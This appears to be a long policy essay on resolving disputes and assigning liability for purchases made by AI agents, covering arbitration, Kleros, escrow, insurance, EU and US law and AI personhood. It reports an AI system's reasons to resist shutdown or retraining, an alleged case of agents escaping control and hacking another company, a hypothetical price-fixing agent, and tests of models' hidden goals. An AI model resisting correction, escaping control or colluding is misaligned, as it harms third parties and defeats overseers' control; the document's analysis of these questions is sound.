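A registry of AI agents could copy this arrangement. Visa already requires agent providers to register, and registration could commit a provider to refunding a user or suspending an agent ten business days after a panel orders it, unless the provider goes to court first. The UDRP works for domain names because its panels decide only three narrow questions and leave all other disputes to the courts. A panel for agent transactions could similarly decide whether a purchase exceeded a signed price limit, but whether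 a flight was a sensible choice would be much too broad a question.

### Kleros and paying jurors to agree

Kleros, which launched in 2018, uses jurors instead of company staff to decide disputes. People who want to serve stake a digital token called PNK, and a program draws jurors at random, with better odds for larger stakes. The jurors, usually three, read the evidence online and vote. Those who voted with the majority share the fees and some of the tokens that the minority staked. If the disputed money is held in a program that carries out Kleros's rulings, the program pays the winner. Kleros decided somewhat more than 1,000 cases in its first few years, far fewer than eBay, and many of them were about whether an entry belonged on an online list.

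The theory is that jurors who can't consult one another will converge on the truth, since it is the most obvious answer to agree on. This works if the truth is easy to see. Suppose a juror in the sensor case finds the word "harbour" deep in the agents' messages and concludes that the buyer should win. She thinks each of the other two jurors has only a 30% chance of noticing it. She will be in the majority if at least one of them votes as she does:

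chance of being in the majority if she votes for the buyer = 1 − 0.7² = 51%

chance of being in the majority if she votes for the seller = 1 − 0.3² = 91%

If she earns $5 for voting with the majority and loses $10 for voting with the minority, her honest vote costs her $2.35 on average, while the wrong one earns her $3.65. She does best by guessing what a hurried reader would conclude, and has little reason to read through the messages.

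Appeals reduce this problem. The loser can pay for a larger panel, which grows from three jurors to seven and then to 15, and Kleros bases jurors' rewards on the final result. A juror who expects an appeal therefore gains by predicting what a more careful panel would decide. But each round costs more, so small cases will normally end with the first vote.

Jurors could also be bribed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, pointed out in 2015 that an attacker could promise to pay jurors slightly more than the majority would earn if they vote for the wrong side and end up in the minority. Each juror then earns more by voting for the wrong side, however the others vote. If every juror reasons this way, the wrong side wins unanimously and the attacker owes nothing.

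Kleros has one well-known success in court. A Mexican landlord went to arbitration over unpaid rent under a lease whose arbitration clause provided for the use of Kleros. The arbitrator collected the written arguments and submitted the dispute to Kleros, whose jurors sided with the landlord. The arbitrator put the jurors' decision into a signed award in 2020, and a court in the state of Jalisco enforced it in 2021.

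The case is a useful model because it shows how to turn an online vote into an award that a judge recognises. It offers little guidance on how a court would treat a vote on its own, because the court was considering an award from a named arbitrator in an ordinary rent dispute. Even with such an award, a loser elsewhere could object that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to strangers. Without one, nobody can appeal from Kleros to a court. The program pays the winner first, and the loser has to sue to get the money back, which requires knowing who the other party is.

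### Putting the sensor payment in escrow

Escrow would have spared the sensor firm from having to find a German lawyer or a German bank account to get its money back. Suppose the two agents had agreed that an escrow company would hold the $19,000 for 21 days and then pay the seller unless the firm complained. The sensors arrive in the first week, and three of them fail after somebody leaves them in a bucket of water overnight. The firm complains, so the escrow company holds the money until the arbitrator rules, then pays whichever side the arbitrator names.

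Escrow doesn't change the merits of the dispute. The seller has a good case on the bare order and would probably still get its money, only later. The protocol Stone proposed to the IETF relies on the same escrow arrangement.

The seller pays for this by waiting. If it borrows at 8% a year, the delay costs:

$19,000 × 0.08 × 21/365 = $87.45

That is just under 0.5% of the price, or about 3% of the profit if the seller makes $3,000 on the order. A small seller that borrows at 20% would lose about $219. A dispute that holds the money for another 60 days adds $250 at the 8% rate. The escrow company also charges a fee, and even a 1% fee would be $190, more than the interest at 8% without a dispute.

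These sums are small for one sale, but a seller with 200 such orders a year would have about $219,000 tied up at any time, which could be more than its bank will lend. Escrow also costs money on every order, while only a few go wrong. Enforcing an award in Germany might cost around €4,000, so even counting only the interest, escrow is cheaper only if more than about one order in fifty would otherwise end in enforcement. It makes most sense for a first purchase from an unknown seller.

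Three weeks is also too short to reveal slow corrosion in the sensors. Holding the full price for 120 days would cost the seller about $500. Building contracts often hold back a tenth of the price instead. Doing that here for 120 days would cost the seller $50, but would leave only $1,900 to compensate the buyer.

Whoever holds the disputed money must be legally allowed to do so. Klungness and colleagues warn that a US platform that can pause or redirect its users' funds may need a money transmitter's licence in every state where it operates, as well as federal registration. An arbitration institution would do better to instruct a licensed escrow company than to hold the money itself.

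A program on a blockchain can also act as the escrow. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (Arnone and Giacalone, 2026) proposes a system in which such a program holds and releases funds, an AI system helps users organise their claims, and people make the decisions that need judgement. The design has not been tested on real disputes. It would give x402 users a protection they lack, since they have no right to reverse an ordinary x402 payment. FBT Gibbons note that many issuers of digital dollars can freeze them, but mostly do so only when a government or court asks.

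### Closing the account

A seller may owe more than the system holds. The escrow company in the sensor case has $19,000 and can't pay for divers to remove the sensors. An eBay seller can empty its account before the complaints arrive. When the money held doesn't cover the debt, the platform can only exclude the seller. Exclusion can still force the seller to pay, as the reputation models predict, because it would otherwise lose future sales.

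Card networks use this sanction systematically. Chargeflow reports that in the United States and several other regions, Visa's monitoring programme applies to a merchant with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, if they make up at least 1.5% of its online Visa sales. The merchant can then face penalties, and its acquirer may close its account. Mastercard also keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped, which is very close to the public record of defaulters that arbitration lacks. An entry normally stays on the list for five years.

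But exclusion can harm the wrong company, because these programmes count a dispute caused by a buyer's faulty agent the same way as one caused by a dishonest seller. A merchant near the threshold could protect itself by refusing all agents. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have barred software that places orders without human review unless eBay permits it. Visa can remove an agent provider from its programme, which is one of the few sanctions here that penalises the company whose software made the mistake.

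### Fast mistakes and interested judges

When enforcement is quick, wrong decisions also take effect quickly. In December 2014 a fault in RepricerExpress, a program that set prices for independent sellers on Amazon, cut many of their prices to one penny for about an hour. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but its warehouses had already sent some of the goods. A faulty update to a popular buying agent could cause far more bad orders. The Consumer Bankers Association has warned that widespread agent errors could overwhelm the dispute system, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*, a press release from a company that sells dispute services.

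A short delay before payment is cheap protection. Waiting three days before releasing the sensor money would cost the seller $12.49 in interest and give someone time to notice that the same program had just issued 10,000 identical refunds. Banks can usually reverse a mistaken chargeback because they know both parties, but a blockchain program usually can't recover money it has paid to an anonymous wallet.

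The other danger is that the company holding the money has its own interest in the result. Amazon competes for sales with the merchants whose accounts it can close. Until 2019, its German terms let it block or close a seller's account immediately without giving reasons. After Germany's competition authority investigated, Amazon agreed to explain such decisions and give 30 days' notice of ordinary terminations. An EU regulation from the same year imposed similar duties on other platforms, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it.

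Marketplaces now also offer their own shopping agents. An outside arbitrator should decide complaints about those agents, and the marketplace should only move the money. Amazon's contract with its American sellers already sends their claims against the company to arbitration, and a seller who wins can ask a court to enforce the award if Amazon doesn't pay.

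## Who pays when the agent cannot be held liable?

An AI agent has no money, so someone else must pay for the harm it causes. So far, courts have looked to the company that runs the software or the person who uses it. If that party has few assets, a ruling can't fully compensate the victim, and the threat of one gives little reason to prevent the harm. Insurance and bonds can help with both problems, but they have drawbacks.

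### An award against software

Suppose an arbitrator ordered the purchasing agent itself to repay the sensor firm's $19,000. The agent may control a digital wallet, but PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that it cannot own the money in it under US law. That money probably belongs to the sensor firm, so the firm would be paying itself. Nobody can shame or imprison a program, and deleting it achieves nothing if the provider can immediately start an identical copy.

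In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity would, if accepted, likewise have left the customer with a claim against part of a website, which could not pay. The customer had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights after a grandmother's death. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument, found that the reduced fares would have cost $979.48, and ordered the airline to pay the difference of $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

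The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission". It also rejected the airline's point that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never filed a copy, so a better-prepared company might do better. Small-claims decisions also don't bind other courts.

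In later rulings, courts agree that the software is not the party to sue, but they differ on when the company behind it has to pay. In China, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that the court held that an AI system cannot act as anyone's agent and that the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider. The court also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the provider was at fault.

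This ruling would do little to help the German sensor seller if its sales agent had promised waterproof sensors. The seller uses its agent to make offers to customers, whereas nobody had set up the Chinese chatbot to offer compensation.

A Munich court was much stricter in May 2026, holding Google directly liable after its AI-written search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges reasoned that the summaries had their own wording, that they contained claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The ruling is only an interim injunction, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

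Neither case involved a purchase, but the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involved a shopping agent. ZwillGen explains that Amazon blamed Perplexity because its servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site, but the Ninth Circuit attributed the access to the user. That ruling covers only computer access, but if courts took the same view of financial losses, many would fall on people who can't afford them.

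### Too little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause have less reason to prevent it. A person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

Suppose a small company runs an AI agent that orders replacement parts for factories. The wrong part could cause a fire that does $1,000,000 of damage, and the chance of this is 10% a year. For $20,000 a year, the company could check every order against the manufacturer's specifications, which would cut the chance to 5%. The checks are clearly worth buying:

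harm prevented = (0.10 − 0.05) × $1,000,000 = $50,000 a year

But if the company has only $50,000 to lose, the checks reduce its own expected loss by just 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. It would have to spend $20,000 to save $2,500, so it won't. If *A* is the amount it has at stake, checking pays only if:

0.05*A* ≥ $20,000, or *A* ≥ $400,000

Shavell treats care as effort, so taking care doesn't reduce the assets a victim could claim. If the $20,000 spent on care came out of those assets, the threshold would fall slightly, to $380,000.

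The company will also take on work it should refuse. Without the checks, its own expected loss is $5,000 a year, so it will accept any work that earns more than that, even though the expected harm is $100,000.

These figures assume strict liability, which makes the company pay for any fire its agent causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Checking its orders would then free it from liability completely, instead of only halving the risk, so it saves 10% of *A* and the threshold falls to $200,000. Shavell proves this more generally: injurers with limited assets start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence. However, the rule depends on whether a court can tell afterwards which precautions were reasonable and whether the company took them. That is difficult when experts don't agree on how much testing an AI agent needs.

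### Who can prevent the mistake?

Wagman proposes putting the loss on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Her example is the card industry's switch to chips, when the party that had not adopted the technology became responsible for certain counterfeit losses. That rule was easy to apply because anyone could see who had a chip reader. It is much harder to tell whether a bad purchase came from the user's instruction or the provider's model.

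The principal chooses the task, sets the spending limit and decides how much to check. If the principal pays for the agent's mistakes, it has a reason to write clear instructions and to avoid handing a $1,000,000 decision to a cheap agent. This rule also protects a seller who delivered what was ordered. But the principal usually can't inspect or repair the model, and a consumer or new company may have few assets to pay with.

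The provider can fix an error for all its users at once. If a fault costs 10,000 users $40 each, the total loss is $400,000, and a $20,000 repair that halves the losses saves $200,000. No user would pay for that repair to save $20. Liability would make the provider pay for it, unless the cap in its terms removes most of that liability. But if the provider were responsible for everything, users might take less care with their instructions.

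Strict liability can apply to either of them. It is most useful against providers, because the user wouldn't have to prove carelessness from logs that the provider controls. It also gives the provider a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of. If one order in 100 goes wrong and the average loss is $50, strict liability adds about 50 cents to the cost of an order, and the provider can include that in its price. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation. That concern is fair if every disappointing answer counts as a defect, but weak if the rule covers only measurable failures, such as exceeding a recorded price limit.

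A sensible division would make the principal liable to the counterparty and the provider liable to the principal. The provider would be strictly liable when its agent breaks an instruction that a program can check, and otherwise liable for carelessness. The missing "waterproof" could fall under the strict rule if the log contains the original instruction.

### Insurance or a bond

None of this helps if the liable party can't pay. A law could require the parts company to insure against the full $1,000,000. Excluding the insurer's costs, a fair premium would be $100,000 a year without the checks and $50,000 with them. An insurer that can see whether the company checks its orders would offer the lower premium only if the company does, so the company would spend $20,000 on checks to save $50,000 in premiums.

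If the insurer can't tell whether a company runs the checks, the premium is the same either way. A fully insured company then has no reason to pay for them, and so has less reason to take care than when it stood to lose its own $50,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that in this situation compulsory insurance can be worse than requiring companies to have more assets.

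The parts company could instead post a bond, which it would lose if it caused harm and didn't pay. A $400,000 bond would be just large enough to make the checks worth buying. The company would have to raise most of that money from investors, who would have a reason to find out whether it checks its orders.

| What is at stake | Saved by $20,000 of checks | Does checking pay? | Most a victim can recover |
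|---|---|---|---|
| The company's $50,000, strict liability | $2,500 | No | $50,000 |
| The company's $50,000, negligence | $5,000 | No | $50,000 |
| A $400,000 bond that includes the company's own money, strict liability | $20,000 | Only just | $400,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer sees the checks | $50,000 | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Full insurance, but the insurer can't see them | $0 | No | $1,000,000 |

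Bonds are expensive because they tie up money. If the company borrows at 8% and the deposit earns 4%, a $400,000 bond costs $16,000 a year. Adding the checks and the remaining expected harm gives a total cost of:

$16,000 + $20,000 + $50,000 = $86,000

That is less than the $100,000 of expected harm without a bond. But if the deposit earns nothing, the bond costs $32,000 and the total rises to $102,000, slightly more than with no bond. Insurance from a company that can see the checks would bring the total down to $70,000 plus the insurer's costs.

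Both requirements can also exclude companies that ought to be in business. The parts company has only $50,000, so it can't pay a $50,000 premium and $20,000 for checks, even if its customers would later pay it far more than that. For the same reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum level of assets is always lower than the full harm.

Insurance suits rare, large losses, as long as someone can test the agent and retest it after each update. A bond suits small trades with strangers, where a few thousand dollars may cover the largest likely loss and nobody wants to pay for testing.

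### What European law covers

Wagman doubts that the companies writing payment protocols will agree among themselves on who is liable, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. That leaves legislators to settle much of the question.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can't cap or exclude this liability in their terms.

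The sensor firm can't use these rules, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, certain damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The rules exclude purely financial losses and damage to property used only for business, so the family with flights for the wrong weekend can't claim either. They might have a case if their agent ordered an incompatible charger that burned down their kitchen, but they would have to show that the agent's software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

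The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent can still be liable for the result.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal made little difference to the sensor firm, because the proposal covered only claims outside contract, and an ordinary purchasing agent probably wouldn't have counted as high-risk. Businesses must still rely on their contracts and on each country's fault rules.

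### What American law covers

US law on these losses comes mainly from the states. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Utah adopted a similar rule for consumer protection cases in 2024. These statutes rule out the argument Air Canada tried, but they don't make anyone liable without fault. In California, defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

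Courts haven't decided whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties later settled. Even a ruling that AI agents are products would do little for a buyer who has lost only money, because many states limit product liability claims for purely financial losses.

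Congress has passed no general law on liability for AI agents. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so the exclusions matter more for the factory fire than for a wrong order. Purely financial losses usually come under professional liability insurance, for which the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion.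 A company whose agent spends money can't assume that its policy covers the agent's mistakes without reading it.

Others sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not pay for the 5% of answers that were expected to be wrong, even though those errors harm customers just as much. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own standard and insures them based on the results. Shavell's argument supports this kind of inspection, though the company earns money from both the standard and the insurance.

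Insurers also have reason to be cautious because one faulty model can produce thousands of claims on the same day. A fire insurer can normally rely on most of its customers not having a fire at once, but customers whose agents all run on the same model could suffer losses together.

### When nobody can find the principal

A trader that nobody can trace may still have enough money to pay a judgment. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes this "disappearing defendant" from a judgment-proof one, who lacks the assets to pay. The two problems call for different remedies.

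Suppose the parts company has $1,000,000 but operates through anonymous wallets, and victims have a 30% chance of identifying it. The checks would then save it:

0.05 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $15,000

The company won't spend $20,000 on checks that save it less than that. The checks become worthwhile once its chance of being identified reaches 40%. A court could also award more than the actual harm against the companies that victims find. At a 30% chance, damages of about $3.3 million would restore the full incentive, but only for a company that could pay them. A company with $50,000 has no more to lose when damages rise, however easy it is to find.

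Identifying traders is usually cheaper than multiplying damages. An agent's hosting provider normally has the user's payment details, and a marketplace could require a verified name before it accepts an agent's orders. If either lets anonymous users trade, it could be held liable for any awards those users fail to pay. That would give it a reason to check identities, because it could recover the money only from users it can find.

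Some agents have no such company behind them, because a person can run an open model on their own computer and pay from their own digital wallet. Reid and colleagues examine open environments, where agents deal with one another under no central authority, but they leave out cases where the human principal breaks the agreed rules. To guard against such a principal, the counterparty has to arrange a bond or escrow in advance. If it goes ahead with neither, it should treat the possible loss as part of the price.

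### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of a job to other agents. Suppose the sensor firm's purchasing agent hires a second company's sourcing agent, which uses a third company's software to summarise product sheets, and that software drops the word "waterproof". The firm has a contract only with the provider of its own agent and may not know that the other two companies exist.

In ordinary agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The same rule would work well here. The firm would claim from its provider, which could then claim from the sourcing company. If the sourcing company's terms cap its liability at $500, the provider would bear the rest of the loss. That is reasonable because the provider chose the sourcing company and accepted its terms. Next time, it can ask for a higher cap or proof of insurance.

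Without such a rule, a provider could give its riskiest work to a company with no assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to a party that has assets and can control the one who causes the harm. A provider that decides which subagents to use and what they may do fits that description. The new EU directive takes a similar approach to the harms it covers, letting a victim claim the full amount from any of the businesses liable for the same damage.

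Arbitration makes disputes along a chain of contracts harder to resolve, because each contract may require a different arbitrator. To avoid conflicting rulings, the companies would have to agree before any dispute arises that every contract in the chain will allow the parties to join a single case.

### People who never agreed to arbitrate

An agent can also harm people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. If the parts company's agent causes a fire that spreads to the building next door, the neighbour can go to court. An award between the factory and the parts company doesn't bind the neighbour, and no clause in the companies' contract can limit what the neighbour recovers.

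The most serious current case arose from testing, not commerce. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' alleged hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The alleged attack involved 700 agents and 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. The state wants civil penalties and stronger safeguards, but penalties wouldn't reimburse Hugging Face, and PYMNTS notes that a hacked company pays for its own clean-up.

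Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Under negligence, a developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, and the victim would bear the whole loss. The case for strict liability is stronger when the victim is a bystander than in a dispute over a purchase, because a user can pick a different agent, set a lower spending limit or pay more for better terms, and a bystander can't. Strict liability would also make developers consider the remaining harm when they decide whether to run a risky agent, provided they have enough money at stake.

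A company that pays a third party for harm caused by its agent may still want to recover the money from its AI provider, possibly through arbitration. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set price. The company using the agent could face an antitrust case and a separate dispute with its AI provider. The underpaid suppliers could sue the company for damages in court, where the provider's liability cap would not limit their claims. The cap probably would apply in arbitration between the company and the provider, so the company might pay the suppliers millions and recover only a year's fees.

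Bystanders also need access to any bond. If only trading partners can claim on it, or if it pays whoever wins first, trading partners could empty the fund through quick arbitration while an injured neighbour is still waiting for a trial. The institution holding the bond could reserve part of it for outsiders and let them choose arbitration once a dispute has arisen. Some would accept in order to get a faster decision backed by money already on deposit, and those who refused would keep their right to go to court.

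## Should an AI agent be able to own assets, sue and be sued?

A legislature could give AI agents only some of the powers of a legal person. Most people who trade with an agent need just one of these, the power to hold money, so that they can collect an award from the agent's side. A company can already hold that money, even if software makes all its decisions. Letting agents bring their own claims is a separate proposal that matters mainly if AI systems come to have goals that nobody gave them.

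### Three powers that can come separately

Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and the law already grants some of them without the others. A company can own land and sue but can't vote or marry. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of ships. A court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against it directly, so a creditor doesn't have to find the owner first. The paper suggests similar treatment for an AI agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and outlives its owner.

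Three parts of the bundle matter for disputes over transactions:

| | Holds assets that a court can seize | Can be a defendant | Can be a claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship under maritime law | The ship is the asset | Yes | No |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes, through human representatives |
| AI agent today | No | No | No |

In Roman law, a slave could not own assets, sue or be sued, but his master could let him trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*. Anyone the slave hadn't paid could then sue the master for up to the value of the fund.

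The firm that bought the sensors would benefit most from the seller's agent being able to own assets. If the German seller's agent traded from an account holding $20,000 that a court could seize, the firm could collect its $19,000 from that account. Being able to sue the agent would help the firm only if nobody could identify the seller. The firm would gain nothing from the agent being able to sue.

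### Registering agents and giving them assets

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two ways to assign legal responsibility for what an agent does. One is to register each agent to a person or organisation that is liable for everything it does. They worry that the law seldom holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or prevent, and that users now give agents instructions as broad as "go make $1 million". The other is to treat the agent like a corporation, with legal personhood and assets in its own name that a court could take. They present this as a possibility to study and don't recommend it outright.

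Their concern about foresight applies more to accidents than to purchases. A buyer normally has to pay for what it ordered whether or not it foresaw the order, and UNCITRAL's model law attributes even an agent's unexpected actions to the user.

Hadfield has since helped to develop the registration route. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report on a workshop of 25 specialists who designed an identifier for agents that works like a car's number plate. A stranger learns nothing from it, but a registry can trace it to the principal if the agent causes harm. They say the scheme could start with existing standards and needs no new legislation. They are more doubtful about personhood, because existing tort, property and company law may already provide accountability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes registering agents as legal objects, each tied to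 an identified person.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become subjects of law in practice, because their actions will either comply with it or break it. Kolt also expects them to become users of law. In one example, a start-up's research agent buys market data, the supplier never delivers, and the agent sues. Agents have no standing to sue today, though Kolt notes that they could hire people to act for them through websites that already offer this service. But the start-up paid for the data and can sue the supplier itself. An agent would need its own right to sue only if it had a loss that no person or company shared.

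### Acting through a company

An AI agent can already get close to legal personhood by running a company. The company owns the bank account, signs contracts and appears in arbitration, while the software decides what the company does. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the members of a limited liability company (LLC) can agree to follow whatever a program decides.

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a program could control a limited liability company (LLC) with no members after its last human member left. Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. To avoid this, Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other. A court seems unlikely to accept this arrangement, and few businesses have any reason to try it, since one human owner is easy to find.

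*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a company designed for this purpose, the "A-corp". Identified humans would own it and AI systems would run it. Every action would carry a digital certificate, and the managing agent could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to make purchases up to $100. A seller could check a public registry within a fraction of a second to see whether an agent could commit the company to a $10,000 order, and the order would fail if it couldn't.

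This would remove many disputes about authority. An A-corp couldn't claim that its agent had acted outside its role, because the law would treat every certified action as the company's own. But like a card limit, this approach wouldn't have caught the missing "waterproof".

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. They propose eventually requiring agents that act in public to use one, and requiring businesses to check the certificates. That seems excessive for a purchase as small as a 20-cent market report. They also suggest a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

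### Rights as a reason to cooperate

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for giving AI systems rights for a different reason, which is to reduce the risk of a catastrophic conflict between them and humans. It considers future systems that are at least as capable as humans and might pursue goals that people don't want. Under its proposal, such systems could make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. The argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

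The argument starts with an AI company that owns a system whose goals only partly match its own. If the match is 40% and a replacement's would be 80%, the company will want to switch the system off or retrain it. The system can predict this and has a reason to resist, which gives the company a reason to act first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between traders who can cheat each other.

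Threatening to punish the system adds little, because it already expects to be switched off. A promise never to switch it off isn't credible, since people could change their minds as AI systems became more powerful. Contracts have a better chance of working because both sides gain from them. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. If such trades continue, each side has more to lose by destroying the other.

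A simplified version shows what this depends on. Let *v* be one side's gain from each trade and δ its discount factor, as in the law merchant model. Peaceful trade is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), and attacking for a one-off gain *G* doesn't pay if:

*v*/(1 − δ) ≥ *G*

With *v* = 1 and δ = 0.9, trade is worth 10, so only a very large gain would justify an attack. With δ = 0.2, trade is worth only 1.25. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month will have a low δ, and a right to make contracts wouldn't by itself raise it.

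Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade with AI systems to give people a reason to keep the peace with them. But a developer could switch off one system and trade with its replacement, which might ask for less because its goals are closer to the developer's. The argument is stronger if the old system's property remains after the shutdown and someone must still spend it on the purposes that system chose.

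They also accept that no court could enforce a promise between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue if it were broken. Courts would enforce only ordinary bargains.

### What would an agent need to sue its principal?

Suppose the sensor firm promises its purchasing agent computing time worth a tenth of whatever the agent saves from the $20,000 budget, to use as it likes. The agent saves $1,000, but the firm never provides the $100 of computing time. The agent currently has no contract to enforce, because the firm can't contract with its own software. Even if a statute allowed such contracts, the agent would face several other problems.

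To sue over computing time it was promised, an AI agent would need an interest of its own. A purchasing agent may have no purpose to use the time for. If it said it wanted the time, that would be weak evidence, because one sentence in its instructions could make it say so. Courts let a company sue for a debt without asking whether it cares about money, and the law could similarly avoid the question for AI agents by treating the promised property as the interest.

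The agent would also need a human representative whom the firm couldn't choose or dismiss. The Whanganui River has two, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. An agent's representative would have a harder job if 17 copies of the agent gave different instructions, or if the provider replaced the model during the case.

The remedy has to be worth something to the agent. Money is useless to an agent that can't keep and spend it. Computing time might be better, or a promise to preserve the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose risks. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the weights may be the wrong thing to save. If an agent's goals depend on its memory of a particular job, saving the weights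 without that memory doesn't preserve the agent.

The hardest problem is that the firm or the provider can switch off the agent bringing the claim, delete its memory or tell it to withdraw. The case would therefore have to be able to proceed without the agent, much as an executor can continue a claim after somebody dies. An outside institution would need a copy of the logs and the agent's memory, and an escrow company would need to hold the $100. Stone's draft protocol would rule out the claim because it allows only principals to file.

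Claims of this kind could also hurt other creditors. A firm close to bankruptcy could promise its agent $19,000, deliberately lose the arbitration, and leave the money under the control of software it still runs. Courts can already reverse transfers that debtors make to keep money from their creditors, and an arbitrator should be suspicious of a principal that doesn't defend itself against its own agent. For an ordinary purchase, all this would cost far more than $100 and wouldn't help the buyer or the seller.

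### Enforceable deals without personhood

Developers may still want to make deals with AI systems, for example to learn whether a system has hidden goals. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) cites a test in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude a deal that included money to spend on things it wanted in return for revealing its misalignment. Claude had to rely on their word because it couldn't have sued them. Salib and Goldstein describe such agreements as unenforceable at best under current law.

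A human guarantor could make promises to AI systems enforceable. The researcher Cleo Nardo proposed in 2025 that people make such promises and bind themselves to keep them through contracts with other people. If the guarantor didn't pay, the other party to the contract could sue. Many US states also allow a trust for a specific purpose, with a named person to enforce it. A developer could give a trustee $10,000 to spend on a purpose an AI system had chosen, and the enforcer could go to court or arbitration if the trustee spent it on something else.

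This arrangement solves the legal problem without giving the system any rights, but it works only if the system believes the offer. Researchers routinely test models with invented scenarios, so a real offer may look like another test. The developer has a similar problem, because an arbitrator may not be able to tell whether the system has revealed all its hidden goals or only a harmless one.

### Would owners use it as a shield?

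If an AI agent is liable for its own debts, its owner may not have to pay them. Claudio Zucca points out that owners could split one business among many AI entities with little money in each, because creating them would cost almost nothing (paper summarised in *Legal Theory Blog's Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose a seller with $500,000 makes 100 sales through one company. If one sale causes a loss of $19,000, the buyer can recover all of it. If the seller instead puts each sale into a separate entity with $5,000, the buyer can recover only $5,000. A law requiring each entity to hold $5,000 wouldn't help, since the seller already complies.

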